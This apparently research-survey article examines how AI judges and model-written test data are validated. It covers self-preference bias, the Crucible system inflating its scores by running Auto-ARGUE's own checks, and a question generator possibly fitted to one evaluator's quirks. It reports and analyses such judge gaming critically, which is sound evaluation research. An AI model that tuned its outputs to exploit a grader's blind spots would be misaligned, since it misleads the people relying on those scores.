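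Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of who writes the test. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation, translate them all, and rank the translations. On translation from four less common languages into English, each model ranked itself first on average. When an independent program scored the translations, each model still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on its rivals' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

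The effect was much smaller when the models wrote in English, where their texts were more varied. In the less common languages, each model repeated its own patterns, and 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavily repeated phrases. Choosing the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias. Generators may also repeat themselves when they write bad answers, because they have little practice at it. This is a guess, but a tester can check it by comparing how repetitive the answers are at each target score. The direction of the bias is also uncertain, since *Silencer* (2025) reports that some models do worse than expected on tests that models wrote.

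*CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, keeps self-preference out of the ranking by never letting a judge score models from its own company. A tester who wants to validate a particular judge can't exclude it, and has to change the generator instead. The clearest design would have at least two generators write answers for every target score, and would include the judge under test, a judge from each generator's family and one from outside those families. People would score the answers without knowing who wrote them or what the targets were. A judge that favors its own family would then give that family's answers extra credit that the outside judge doesn't give and the human scores don't support.

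Some planted errors are easy to notice no matter who wrote them, and changing the generator doesn't fix that. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers into which a language model had inserted contradictions. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences. Every AI reviewer did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones.

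## Exam questions and retrieval reports built around one judge

Some systems use a judge's scores both to improve their writing and to evaluate it. This makes the judge's errors more harmful, because the writing tends to move towards whatever the judge overrates.

In the earlier example of judges with shared errors, suppose a developer generates many answers and keeps those that one of the biased judges scores highest. If quality and errors follow bell curves, each extra point from that judge reflects on average only 0.73 points of real quality, because quality accounts for 73% of the variance in the judge's scores. A second judge from the same family shares the bias, so its scores would rise by an average of 0.91 points for each extra point from the first.

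A writer that learns from the scores may do worse than this, because adding something the judge overrates can be easier than improving the work.

### School test questions tuned to one evaluator

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, describe a system that writes English test questions for American schools. Each request specifies a grade, a curriculum standard, a question type and a difficulty. A language model drafts the question and its answer key, then takes the role of a hostile reviewer in the same conversation, with a list of attacks to try. For a fill-in-the-blank question, it puts each accepted answer into the blank, deletes any that changes the meaning, and looks for valid answers missing from the key.

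A commercial AI evaluator then scores the corrected question on more than 100 criteria. The weakest area limits the overall score, and a question passes if it scores above 0.85 out of 1.

The system uses the evaluator's verdicts to guide later questions, not to revise a failed question until it passes. Each new prompt includes three accepted questions, three rejected ones with the evaluator's reasons, and ten rules drawn from its feedback on the same standard and question type. The system had collected 44,844 of these rules by its final run. Chen and colleagues also rewrote the general instructions for fill-in-the-blank questions over several rounds in response to failures.

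In three weeks the system produced 65,735 questions, and the evaluator scored 43,227 of them. In the final run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 questions covering 755 standards, and 97.8% passed.

With the strongest models, about 98% or more of multiple-choice questions passed from the start, so only the fill-in-the-blank questions had much room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on these rose from 86.2% to 90.2% across all grades as the instructions grew. For Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, the rate for twelfth-grade questions rose from 68.6% to 88.5%. The paper reports no experiment that removes one part of the system at a time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator's feedback.

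Some of the new instructions reduced one kind of error but increased another. In a small check of failed twelfth-grade questions, the number of answer keys that accepted too much fell from eight to three, while the number that left out a valid answer rose from two to four.

### How other judges scored the questions

Chen and colleagues had three judges from other companies score 390 questions without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. Of these, 300 were a random sample with 100 of each type, and the other 90 were questions the evaluator had failed. The table shows how much of the random sample each judge accepted. The last column weights the three types by their numbers in the final run:

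| Judge | Multiple choice, one answer | Multiple choice, several answers | Fill in the blank | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | 98% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 96% | 67% | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 95% | 87% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The pass rate could be 84% or nearly 100%, depending on the judge. Qwen passed almost every question and rejected only 8% of those the evaluator had failed, so its approval is weak evidence that a question is good.

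On all 390 questions, each outside judge agreed with the evaluator on 77% to 79% of verdicts. Kappa was 0.43 for Gemini, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Qwen. After adjusting for how rarely questions fail in real use, kappa was 0.13 to 0.14 for all three. The outside judges didn't agree well with one another either, with a kappa of 0.40 between Gemini and GPT-5.1 and about 0.1 between Qwen and each of the others.

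Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system may be exploiting the evaluator's quirks and that some of its gains may not be real. The outside judges' weak agreement with the evaluator is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. They used a different rubric, which limited rejection to serious defects, and they might have disagreed with the evaluator just as much about questions written without its feedback. A better test would be to have the outside judges score questions from early and late in the process. If the evaluator's pass rate rose and theirs didn't, the system would have learned to satisfy that particular evaluator.

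The evaluator seems to miss at least one kind of fault, which its feedback therefore can't correct. Gemini and GPT-5.1 both rejected 9.9% of the fill-in-the-blank questions that the evaluator had passed, compared with 1% or less of the other types. The most common reason was that the answer key left out a valid answer, so a student could lose the mark for a correct answer.

People could settle which judge is right, but nobody has yet tested the questions on students. Chen and colleagues have prepared a sample of 360 questions for two human raters but report no results.

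### When a search system contains its own judge

Search engine researchers face the same problem when they rank competing systems. Many of them take part in TREC, an annual competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which teams test their systems on the same queries. Human assessors traditionally decided which results were relevant, and language models now do some of this work.

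In the 2024 competition, people and an AI judge called UMBRELA graded how relevant passages were to the queries. Their rankings of 75 systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, and an analysis of the results concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They argue that finding a relevant passage and judging its relevance are the same task, so a good judge also makes a good final step in a search system. Competitions generally allow any automatic method for that step, so a team that adds the judge to its system will get excellent scores from that judge, whether or not people find the results more useful.

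Clarke's team had entered a system designed to show this. It used GPT-4o with a published grading prompt to grade the top results from 15 preliminary searches, then ranked the passages by grade. The system placed 5th by UMBRELA's scores and 28th by human scores.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated every team doing something similar by reordering each system's results according to UMBRELA's grades. The scores people gave consistently improved, so the judge was a useful addition. But after the reordering, UMBRELA gave twelve systems more than 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality, while people gave the same systems only 0.68 to 0.72. Among the top 60 systems, tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the human ranking fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

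Bias probably doesn't explain all of that fall. Reordering every system's results by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and any two judges agree less about systems that are close together. Agreement on how the best systems rank was also weak before the reordering, with a tau of 0.51 for the top 20, compared with 0.44 afterward. The tau of −0.40 for the top five means that the rankings disagreed on seven of ten pairs. Two unrelated rankings of five systems would disagree at least that much 24% of the time.

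Clarke and Dietz take the worry about circularity from *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), by Faggioli and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 regrade an earlier competition. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.86 with the human ranking. Faggioli and colleagues still advised against giving up human assessment, partly because models would be evaluating other models' output and partly because search systems exist to serve people.

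*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2025) argues that searching and judging are the same problem, and that using a model to supply the answers treated as correct limits measured performance. A better system loses marks wherever it differs from that model, just as a perfect judge loses marks when a tester validates it against wrong target scores.

### How the overlap arises, and the Crucible probe

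Teams can include the judge in their system unintentionally. They may pick the same popular open model as the organisers. A developer checking a system's citations may write a prompt much like the judge's, or copy it, since organisers often publish their prompts. Researchers sometimes build the overlap into their own experiments. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, the study that founded research on getting cited by AI search engines used GPT-3.5 to write the answers and a model from the same family to rate how prominent each source was in them.

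*Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Crucible, a system that shares both a model and prompts with its judge. Crucible takes part in competitions where systems read news documents and write a report with citations. The judge, Auto-ARGUE, has a list of key questions, called nuggets, that a good report should answer. It uses Llama 3.3 to check whether each sentence in the report answers a nugget and whether the cited document supports the sentence. Crucible also uses Llama 3.3 to write its own list of nuggets, and builds its report from sentences that answer them. Before selecting those sentences, it can run Auto-ARGUE's checks on the candidates and discard any that fail.

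With this step, the share of citations that Auto-ARGUE rated as supported rose from 0.595 to 0.932, while the share of official questions answered in the report fell slightly, from 0.584 to 0.562. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that circularity may explain the near-perfect citation score. They also read some of the output and believe that the original citations were mostly sound and that the check selected sentences with clearer support. That would help readers, but less than the scores suggest.

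In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) use Crucible to test how far a judge can be misled. They replaced Crucible's list of questions with the official human-written list to simulate a system that could guess every question. The share of official questions answered rose by 44% to 59%. When Crucible also ran the judge's checks on its own sentences, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

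No real system would guess the whole list, so those scores are an upper limit. But Crucible did guess some of it unaided. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it wrote a question that was also on the official list, asking how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay one plaintiff. Guessing should be easier when a language model drafts the official questions, as is now common.

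There is little evidence on whether the high-scoring reports are better. Dietz and colleagues compared two of them on a single topic and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. In one 2025 competition, checking citations raised Crucible's automatic score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all its checked versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another, where people assessed the citations, scores for different methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The two competitions had different tasks, so their score levels aren't comparable. But the automatic scores no longer separated Crucible's checked versions, while people still found large differences between methods.

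Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and prompts secret and running the competing systems on a platform that hides both. This stops a team from selecting its sentences with the judge's exact checks, but the team can still use the judge's model or guess questions that a similar model wrote.

### DoGMaTiQ: source documents and a second model family

*DoGMaTiQ* describes a system meant to replace the human question writers without making the ranking circular. The system summarises each source document, writes questions and answers from the summaries, merges duplicates and keeps the best 20 for each topic. One version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the questions and another used Llama 3.3. Ten of the 59 competing systems in the main test used Crucible, which also runs on Llama.

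The table gives Kendall's tau between the ranking from each version's questions and three reference rankings:

| Reference ranking | Claude's questions | Llama's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human questions, checked by Auto-ARGUE | 0.734 | 0.319 |
| The same, with one system per team (12 systems) | 0.748 | 0.485 |
| Human questions, checked by people | 0.505 | 0.505 |

Under Llama's questions, the ten Crucible systems formed a separate group with inflated scores, which *DoGMaTiQ* gives as the main reason for the low figure of 0.319. The second row fits this explanation. Keeping one system per team removes most of any group of near-identical entries, and it shrinks the gap between the versions by more than a third. The remaining gap may mean that Claude wrote better questions. Llama's were accurate but less suited to the person who requested the report.

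The last row is harder to explain. Overall, the rankings from Llama's and Claude's questions match people's ranking equally well, but Llama's should match it less well if its questions had unfairly favoured ten systems. Claude's questions did clearly better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking (0.383 to 0.287). Changing the question writer therefore has a much clearer advantage when Auto-ARGUE also produces the reference ranking than when people do.

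The documents evidently didn't prevent circularity by themselves, because Llama's questions came from the same documents by the same procedure and the Crucible systems' scores were still inflated. This counts against the possibility, raised earlier, that the documents did much to prevent it. They make it less likely that an answer rests only on a model's judgment, but a model still selects which facts are important enough to ask about, and similar models may choose the same ones.

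Using Claude to write the questions removes the advantage of sharing a model with the question writer, but only while no competing system uses Claude. *DoGMaTiQ* predicts that a version of Crucible built on Claude would get inflated scores from Claude's questions. Llama also refined Claude's questions and checked the reports against them, so a system could still be tuned to Llama's checks.

### TimeSeriesExamAgent: separate roles and shallow checks

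Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, list their safeguards against circularity explicitly. Their system writes multiple-choice questions about measurements over time, such as heart traces and share prices. It doesn't need a judge to grade the exam, because each question has an answer key. But models write the questions, check them and choose which ones to keep:

| Job | Models |
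|---|---|
| Propose topics | GPT-4o |
| Write the questions | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Verify the questions | GPT-4o |
| Try them out as students | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |
| Take the finished exam | GPT-4o, o3-mini, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 |

The first safeguard is to use different model families for the main jobs. Claude writes the questions, so no Anthropic model takes the exam. This rules out the source of bias most like self-preference, a model answering questions that its own family wrote. However, GPT-4o helps to choose the questions and then takes the exam, so selection by a judge could still bias the results.

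The system compares the two students on three sample questions from each template. It rejects the template if GPT-4o-mini gets more right than GPT-4o, on the grounds that a sound question shouldn't favour the weaker model. Three questions are too few for this test. If the students were equally able, each got 44% right and their errors were unrelated, GPT-4o-mini would still score higher on about a third of templates by chance. The system rejected 17.8% of first attempts because GPT-4o-mini scored higher.

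Gwiazda and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect how other models rank. But it could raise GPT-4o's own score by removing templates on which GPT-4o did badly. GPT-4o came fifth of the six, but a low rank doesn't rule out an advantage, as the test with planted errors showed.

The second safeguard is to limit what the verifier checks. GPT-4o checks only whether a question is relevant, requires the data to answer, and is unambiguous. It doesn't determine which answer is correct, so its mistakes about the subject can't enter the answer key, but a wrong answer key can still pass the check. GPT-4o rejected only 0.8% of first attempts, so it also had little effect on the exam.

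A program calculates each answer from the data or takes it from existing outside labels, such as a diagnosis attached to a heart trace. This protects the answer keys. No model's opinion is treated as the truth when the answer comes from an outside label, but calculated answers still depend on a rule from Claude, and the rule can be wrong.

One of the published examples asks whether a share price shows strong momentum. Claude's program combines three measures into a score, and calls the momentum strong if the score is at least 0.7 and the price has moved in the same direction for five days in a row. A price that repeatedly rises for three days and falls for one, gaining 10% or more overall, scores about 0.72 but never has a five-day run. The program therefore reports that the market is moving sideways with no clear trend. A person who compared a few of the answers with their charts would probably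 notice the mismatch.

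## Test cases requested by outcome and checked by people

A developer who is still working out what an AI judge should look for needs only a few test cases at a time and can read every one. EvalAssist, an open-source tool from IBM, generates these cases. The developer requests a number of cases for each outcome, reads them and decides what verdict each one deserves. This is the strongest practical argument for having a model write answers for a requested outcome, because the developer checks whether each answer matches the request.

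### How EvalAssist works

*Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who wants a judge to find biased sentences in news articles. The developer writes a question ("Is the text biased?") and a description of each outcome. At first, the developer describes a biased text as one "considering only one perspective" and a non-biased text as one that considers several. The developer then picks a subject area, a length, a persona such as an opinion columnist, and how many cases to generate for each outcome. The developer can also request borderline cases, which fit no outcome clearly.

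In this example, the model writes a borderline text criticising a government policy. The developer considers it biased, but the judge labels it non-biased because it mentions more than one viewpoint. The judge applied the description correctly, but the description is flawed because a text can mention several views and still favour one. The developer changes it to "favoring one side, group, or outcome", and the judge then labels a lightly edited version of the text biased.

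EvalAssist shows the prompt behind each case and the judge's explanation of its verdict. The user can also highlight a passage and have the model rephrase, lengthen, shorten or replace it. For instance, changing "technical jobs" to "non-technical careers" in a sentence about women struggling at work tests whether the verdict depends on that detail.

Reading the cases matters because some miss the requested outcome. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek V3 was asked to write a toxic reply from a customer service agent about updating billing details. It wrote a polite answer that called the process "a bit cumbersome", which a reader would mark as non-toxic.

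However, the user can't see everything the model writes. Before writing a borderline case, the model writes its own definition of "borderline", which the tool hides. For toxicity, this definition covered text that someone could find offensive or controversial but that wasn't openly toxic. The user's criterion already treated text as toxic if any culture might find it controversial, so most of these "borderline" cases belonged in the toxic category. Showing the user the definition would have revealed how broad the criterion was before the model wrote any cases.

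### The study of 24 practitioners

Do and colleagues tested the generator with 24 people who evaluate text as part of their work at a large technology company. Each person developed one criterion with the generator and another without it. One was for bias and had two outcomes, and the other was for politeness and had three. The order varied between participants, as did which criterion they developed with the generator. Without the generator, participants could write their own cases or use ten real examples that the researchers supplied, and 13 participants used the examples.

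Do and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B both to write the test cases and to judge them because it was fast and did reasonably well in early trials. Santillán Cooper and colleagues recommend using separate models for the two tasks.

The researchers measured participants' preferences, workload, satisfaction and agreement with the judge. They measured agreement separately on the cases participants had used to refine the criterion and on 20 validation texts per task, which each participant had labelled before the session. Some of the validation texts were real, and GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the rest.

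| Measure | With the generator | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases per participant | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Words per test case | 32 | 16 |
| Satisfaction with the final criterion (median, 1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |
| Judge agreed with the participant on the test cases | 85% | 89% |
| Judge agreed with the participant on the validation texts | 57% | 59% |

Twenty participants (83%) preferred the generator, mostly for its speed and the variety of cases. Two preferred working without it and two had no preference. With the generator, participants produced more and longer cases in about the same time, and they didn't rate the work as more or less demanding. The differences in satisfaction and agreement were not statistically significant.

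Do and colleagues conclude that generated cases worked as well as hand-made or real ones for refining criteria and aligning the judge with the user. The results are compatible with this, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Treating the two sets of validation scores as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the generator's effect from about 10 percentage points worse to 6 points better.

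The study also doesn't show how much either method helped, because it doesn't compare the final criteria with the participants' first drafts. Random guessing would match participants' judgments on about 42% of the validation texts, averaged over the two tasks, so 57% and 59% are modest results. Five participants with the generator and four without it left the criterion unchanged.

The generator may have discouraged the bad habit of tying the criterion to a specific example or subject. Only one participant did this with the generator, compared with six without it. Rigid rules, such as length requirements, were also less common with the generator (two participants compared with six). But these differences didn't lead to better agreement on the validation texts.

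### Refining a criterion and certifying a judge

Before building the generator, IBM's researchers interviewed five practitioners. Several worried about using models to test themselves, and one called synthetic data a "copy of a copy". This worry matters less when the purpose is to find an unclear criterion, because the useful cases are those where the user disagrees with the judge's verdict. The text about government policy showed that the description of bias was too loose, and would have done so no matter who wrote it. If a case doesn't match its requested outcome, the user relabels it.

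Certifying a judge's accuracy depends on the cases where the judge agrees with the label. That agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the labels are right and the cases are about as hard as real ones. When the same model writes the cases and judges them, its judgments can match the labels even if neither condition holds.

Even with the participants' own labels, the test cases weren't a fair measure of accuracy. Agreement was 28 points lower on the validation texts than on the generated cases, and 30 points lower than on the cases from participants who worked without the generator. Since the drop was about the same with and without the generator, circularity probably wasn't the main cause. Participants had revised their criteria until the judge handled their test cases, so the 85% and 89% partly measure how well they had fitted the criteria to those cases. The validation texts may also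 have been harder, and some participants may have changed their minds about bias or politeness after labelling them.

The remedy is to keep separate cases for validation. Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that tools for building AI judges rarely separate the data used to align a judge from the data used to validate it, although doing so is standard practice in machine learning.

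Circularity can still hide a flaw in the criterion. If the generator and the judge apply the same narrow definition of bias, the generator will write texts that the judge handles easily, and the user may stop refining the criterion too soon. Do and colleagues report that the generated texts were sometimes repetitive and lacked the slang and mistakes of real writing. Users also know which outcome they requested, which could influence their labels. Adding a few real examples is an easy precaution.

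### Choosing real outputs by the judge's scores

Another way to cover the scale is to collect real outputs, have a judge score them, and choose the same number at each score. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) did this in *SparkMe* while developing an AI interviewer. Their judge, Qwen3-30B, compared interview notes with known facts about the person and scored from 1 to 5 how many of the facts the notes contained. To check the judge, they selected 20 sets of notes at each of its scores and had three people rate all 100.

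This gives an even spread of Qwen's scores, which may be quite different from an even spread of deserved scores. A constructed example with two outcomes shows the effect. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are good and 100 are bad, and a judge is right about 90% of each kind. The tester draws 50 answers that the judge called good and 50 that it called bad:

| Judge's verdict | Good answers, all 1,000 | Bad answers, all 1,000 | Good answers, sample of 100 | Bad answers, sample of 100 |
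|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 810 | 10 | 49.4 | 0.6 |
| Bad | 90 | 90 | 25 | 25 |

The judge is 90% accurate overall but gets only 74% of the sample right, because half of the answers it labelled bad are actually good. In the sample, it appears to catch 98% of bad answers and recognise only 66% of good ones, although the true rate for both is 90%. A second judge with the same overall accuracy but unrelated errors would get about 90% of the sample right and look much better than the first.

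These distorted rates can spoil later calculations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using human-labelled answers to estimate how often a judge recognises good and bad answers, and then correcting its results. The usual correction is

share of good answers = (share the judge calls good + b − 1) / (g + b − 1)

where g is the share of good answers that the judge recognises and b is the share of bad ones. The judge in the example calls 82% of all answers good. With the true rates, the formula gives (0.82 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 90%, which is correct. With the rates from the sample, it gives an impossible 124%.

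The tester can correct the problem with human ratings, which don't come from the judge, but also needs to know how common each verdict is. Weighting the two halves of the sample by 82% and 18% gives an accuracy of 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 90%. The share of bad answers that the judge catches is harder to estimate, because the tester has to find bad answers among those the judge called good. More than half of such samples would contain no bad answers that the judge called good, and the tester would then conclude that the judge catches every bad answer.

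*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used this kind of weighting. DeepSeek and Claude judged 3,000 responses, and one of the study's authors labelled all 252 on which they disagreed, along with 252 on which they agreed. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the author on 91.4% of verdicts. Its unweighted match rate on the 504 labelled cases, calculated from the reported figures, was only about 77%. The unweighted rate was lower because disagreements made up half of the labelled cases but only 8.4% of the full set.

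Kim's general rule in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) is to set each answer's probability of human review in advance and weight its human rating by the inverse of that probability. This lets a tester send people more of the answers that the judge scores poorly. In one example with 1,000 answers, the judge explains 80% of the variation in human scores for half of them and 30% for the other half. If people review the second half more often, 94 human ratings make the average score as precise as 200 would without a judge. Reviewing both halves equally would take about 101 ratings by the same formula, so most of the saving comes from the judge's scores and little from choosing which answers people review.

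Anugraha and colleagues don't report how common each of Qwen's scores was among all the notes, so readers can't reweight their results. Qwen's score equalled the human score for 42% of the selected notes and was within one point for 74%. These percentages fit 93 items instead of the stated 100, so seven were probably left out. The three human ratings were all within one point of each other for 82% of the notes. Qwen therefore seems to agree with people less than they agree with one another, but the selection may have made it look worse than it is.

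GPT-4.1 matched the human score for only 31% of the notes, even though its errors did not directly influence which notes were chosen, so choosing Qwen over GPT-4.1 looks reasonable. SparkMe's sample is also well suited to finding out how far to trust a particular score from Qwen, such as a 4, but less suited to finding out how Qwen scores notes that deserve a 4.

### Using models of different sizes

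*Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (Liu, Nam and colleagues, 2025) used models of different sizes to vary quality, rather than asking any model to write badly. Its test set, SynthSimpliEval, contains 260 complicated sentences, each simplified by four Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, all given the same prompt. Liu and colleagues assumed that larger models write better simplifications, and tested whether judges' scores rose with model size.

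The mistakes come from a model's attempts at good simplifications. One original sentence explains that payment systems in chemical plants need strong security. The smallest model wrote that using these systems "helps keep the important things safe", which reverses the relationship. A model told to write a poor simplification might have made a cruder mistake.

To check the assumption that larger models write better simplifications, three language-processing experts rated the four simplifications of each of 20 sentences from 1 to 5. The ratings mostly supported it, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between rating and model size. The experts also agreed with one another much more than raters had on two older test sets.

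Model size is still an imperfect substitute for a human score, and it creates the same problem as a target score. A judge that reproduced the experts' ratings exactly would correlate with size at only 0.76. A judge that recognised the larger models' style could reach a higher correlation while misjudging the sentences where a smaller model did well. Liu and colleagues chose their judges' prompt and scoring method partly by how closely the scores followed model size, which could favour this kind of judge.

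Using four models also doesn't guarantee an even spread of quality. Their sizes give an expected ranking but no scores, and if even the smallest model usually earns a 3, few or no answers will score lower. The method is useful for checking whether a judge can rank models that clearly differ in ability, but people have to score the answers to check whether the judge's scores are right.

### Relabelling 20 answers per score

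A tester with a large set of answers written to target scores can estimate how many hit their targets by having people relabel a sample. The tester draws 20 answers at random from each of the five target scores, and three people score all 100 without seeing the targets, as Bexte and Zesch's annotators did with the science answers. Reading raw items for obvious faults is a separate task that needs only one reader.

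Approving items with their labels in view is a weaker check than scoring them independently, because it is easier to accept a proposed 3 than to arrive at one unprompted. Dev and colleagues had people review the answers that their software generated, and the reviewers accepted every item in three of the four test collections without changes. In the fourth, which contained records of AI agents at work, they edited 14 of the 16 records that a model had tried to make worse, so they were evidently willing to intervene when they saw a problem.

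For small samples, the Wilson interval gives a sensible 95% confidence interval for the share of answers that hit the target. If p is the observed share, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For sets of fewer than 100 items, Arawjo warns against the popular bootstrap method, which resamples the observed results. If all 20 answers hit the target, every resample will too, and the basic bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics from fewer than 15 human labels, so 20 is close to its minimum.

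Here is a constructed audit in which the generator does best at the ends of the scale:

| Target score | Answers on target | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 2 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 3 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 4 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| All | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Checking 20 answers per score can expose a generator that fails badly. Only a third of the science answers written to be partially correct deserved that label. At that rate, a sample of 20 would contain about seven that did, with a confidence interval from 18% to 57%. But 20 answers are too few to distinguish a score where 70% of answers match the target from one where 90% do. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either side of 80% takes roughly 60 answers per score, and narrowing it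 to 5 points takes about 250. To show that at least 90% of answers match the target, people would have to relabel 35 and find that all of them match.

These intervals assume the answers are independent, so near copies make the intervals too narrow. They also ignore human error. If the generator hits its target 90% of the time and the final human score is right 90% of the time, the audit will find only about 81% on target. Vague rubrics make this worse. For SparkMe's notes, all three raters gave the same score in only 39% of cases. A tester should report how often the raters agreed, because a low share on target may reflect an unclear rubric as well as a poor generator.

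The audit puts the share of correct target scores somewhere between 71% and 87%, so a judge that matches 85% of the targets in the full set could be nearly perfect or could be repeating some of the generator's errors. Comparing the judge with the human scores on the 100 audited answers avoids this ambiguity. If it matches 85 of them, its accuracy on answers like these is between 77% and 91%.

The 100 relabelled answers are therefore a small validation set. Some scores may need extra answers, because answers that missed their target score will have moved to other scores. At two minutes per answer, the three raters would need about ten hours in total.
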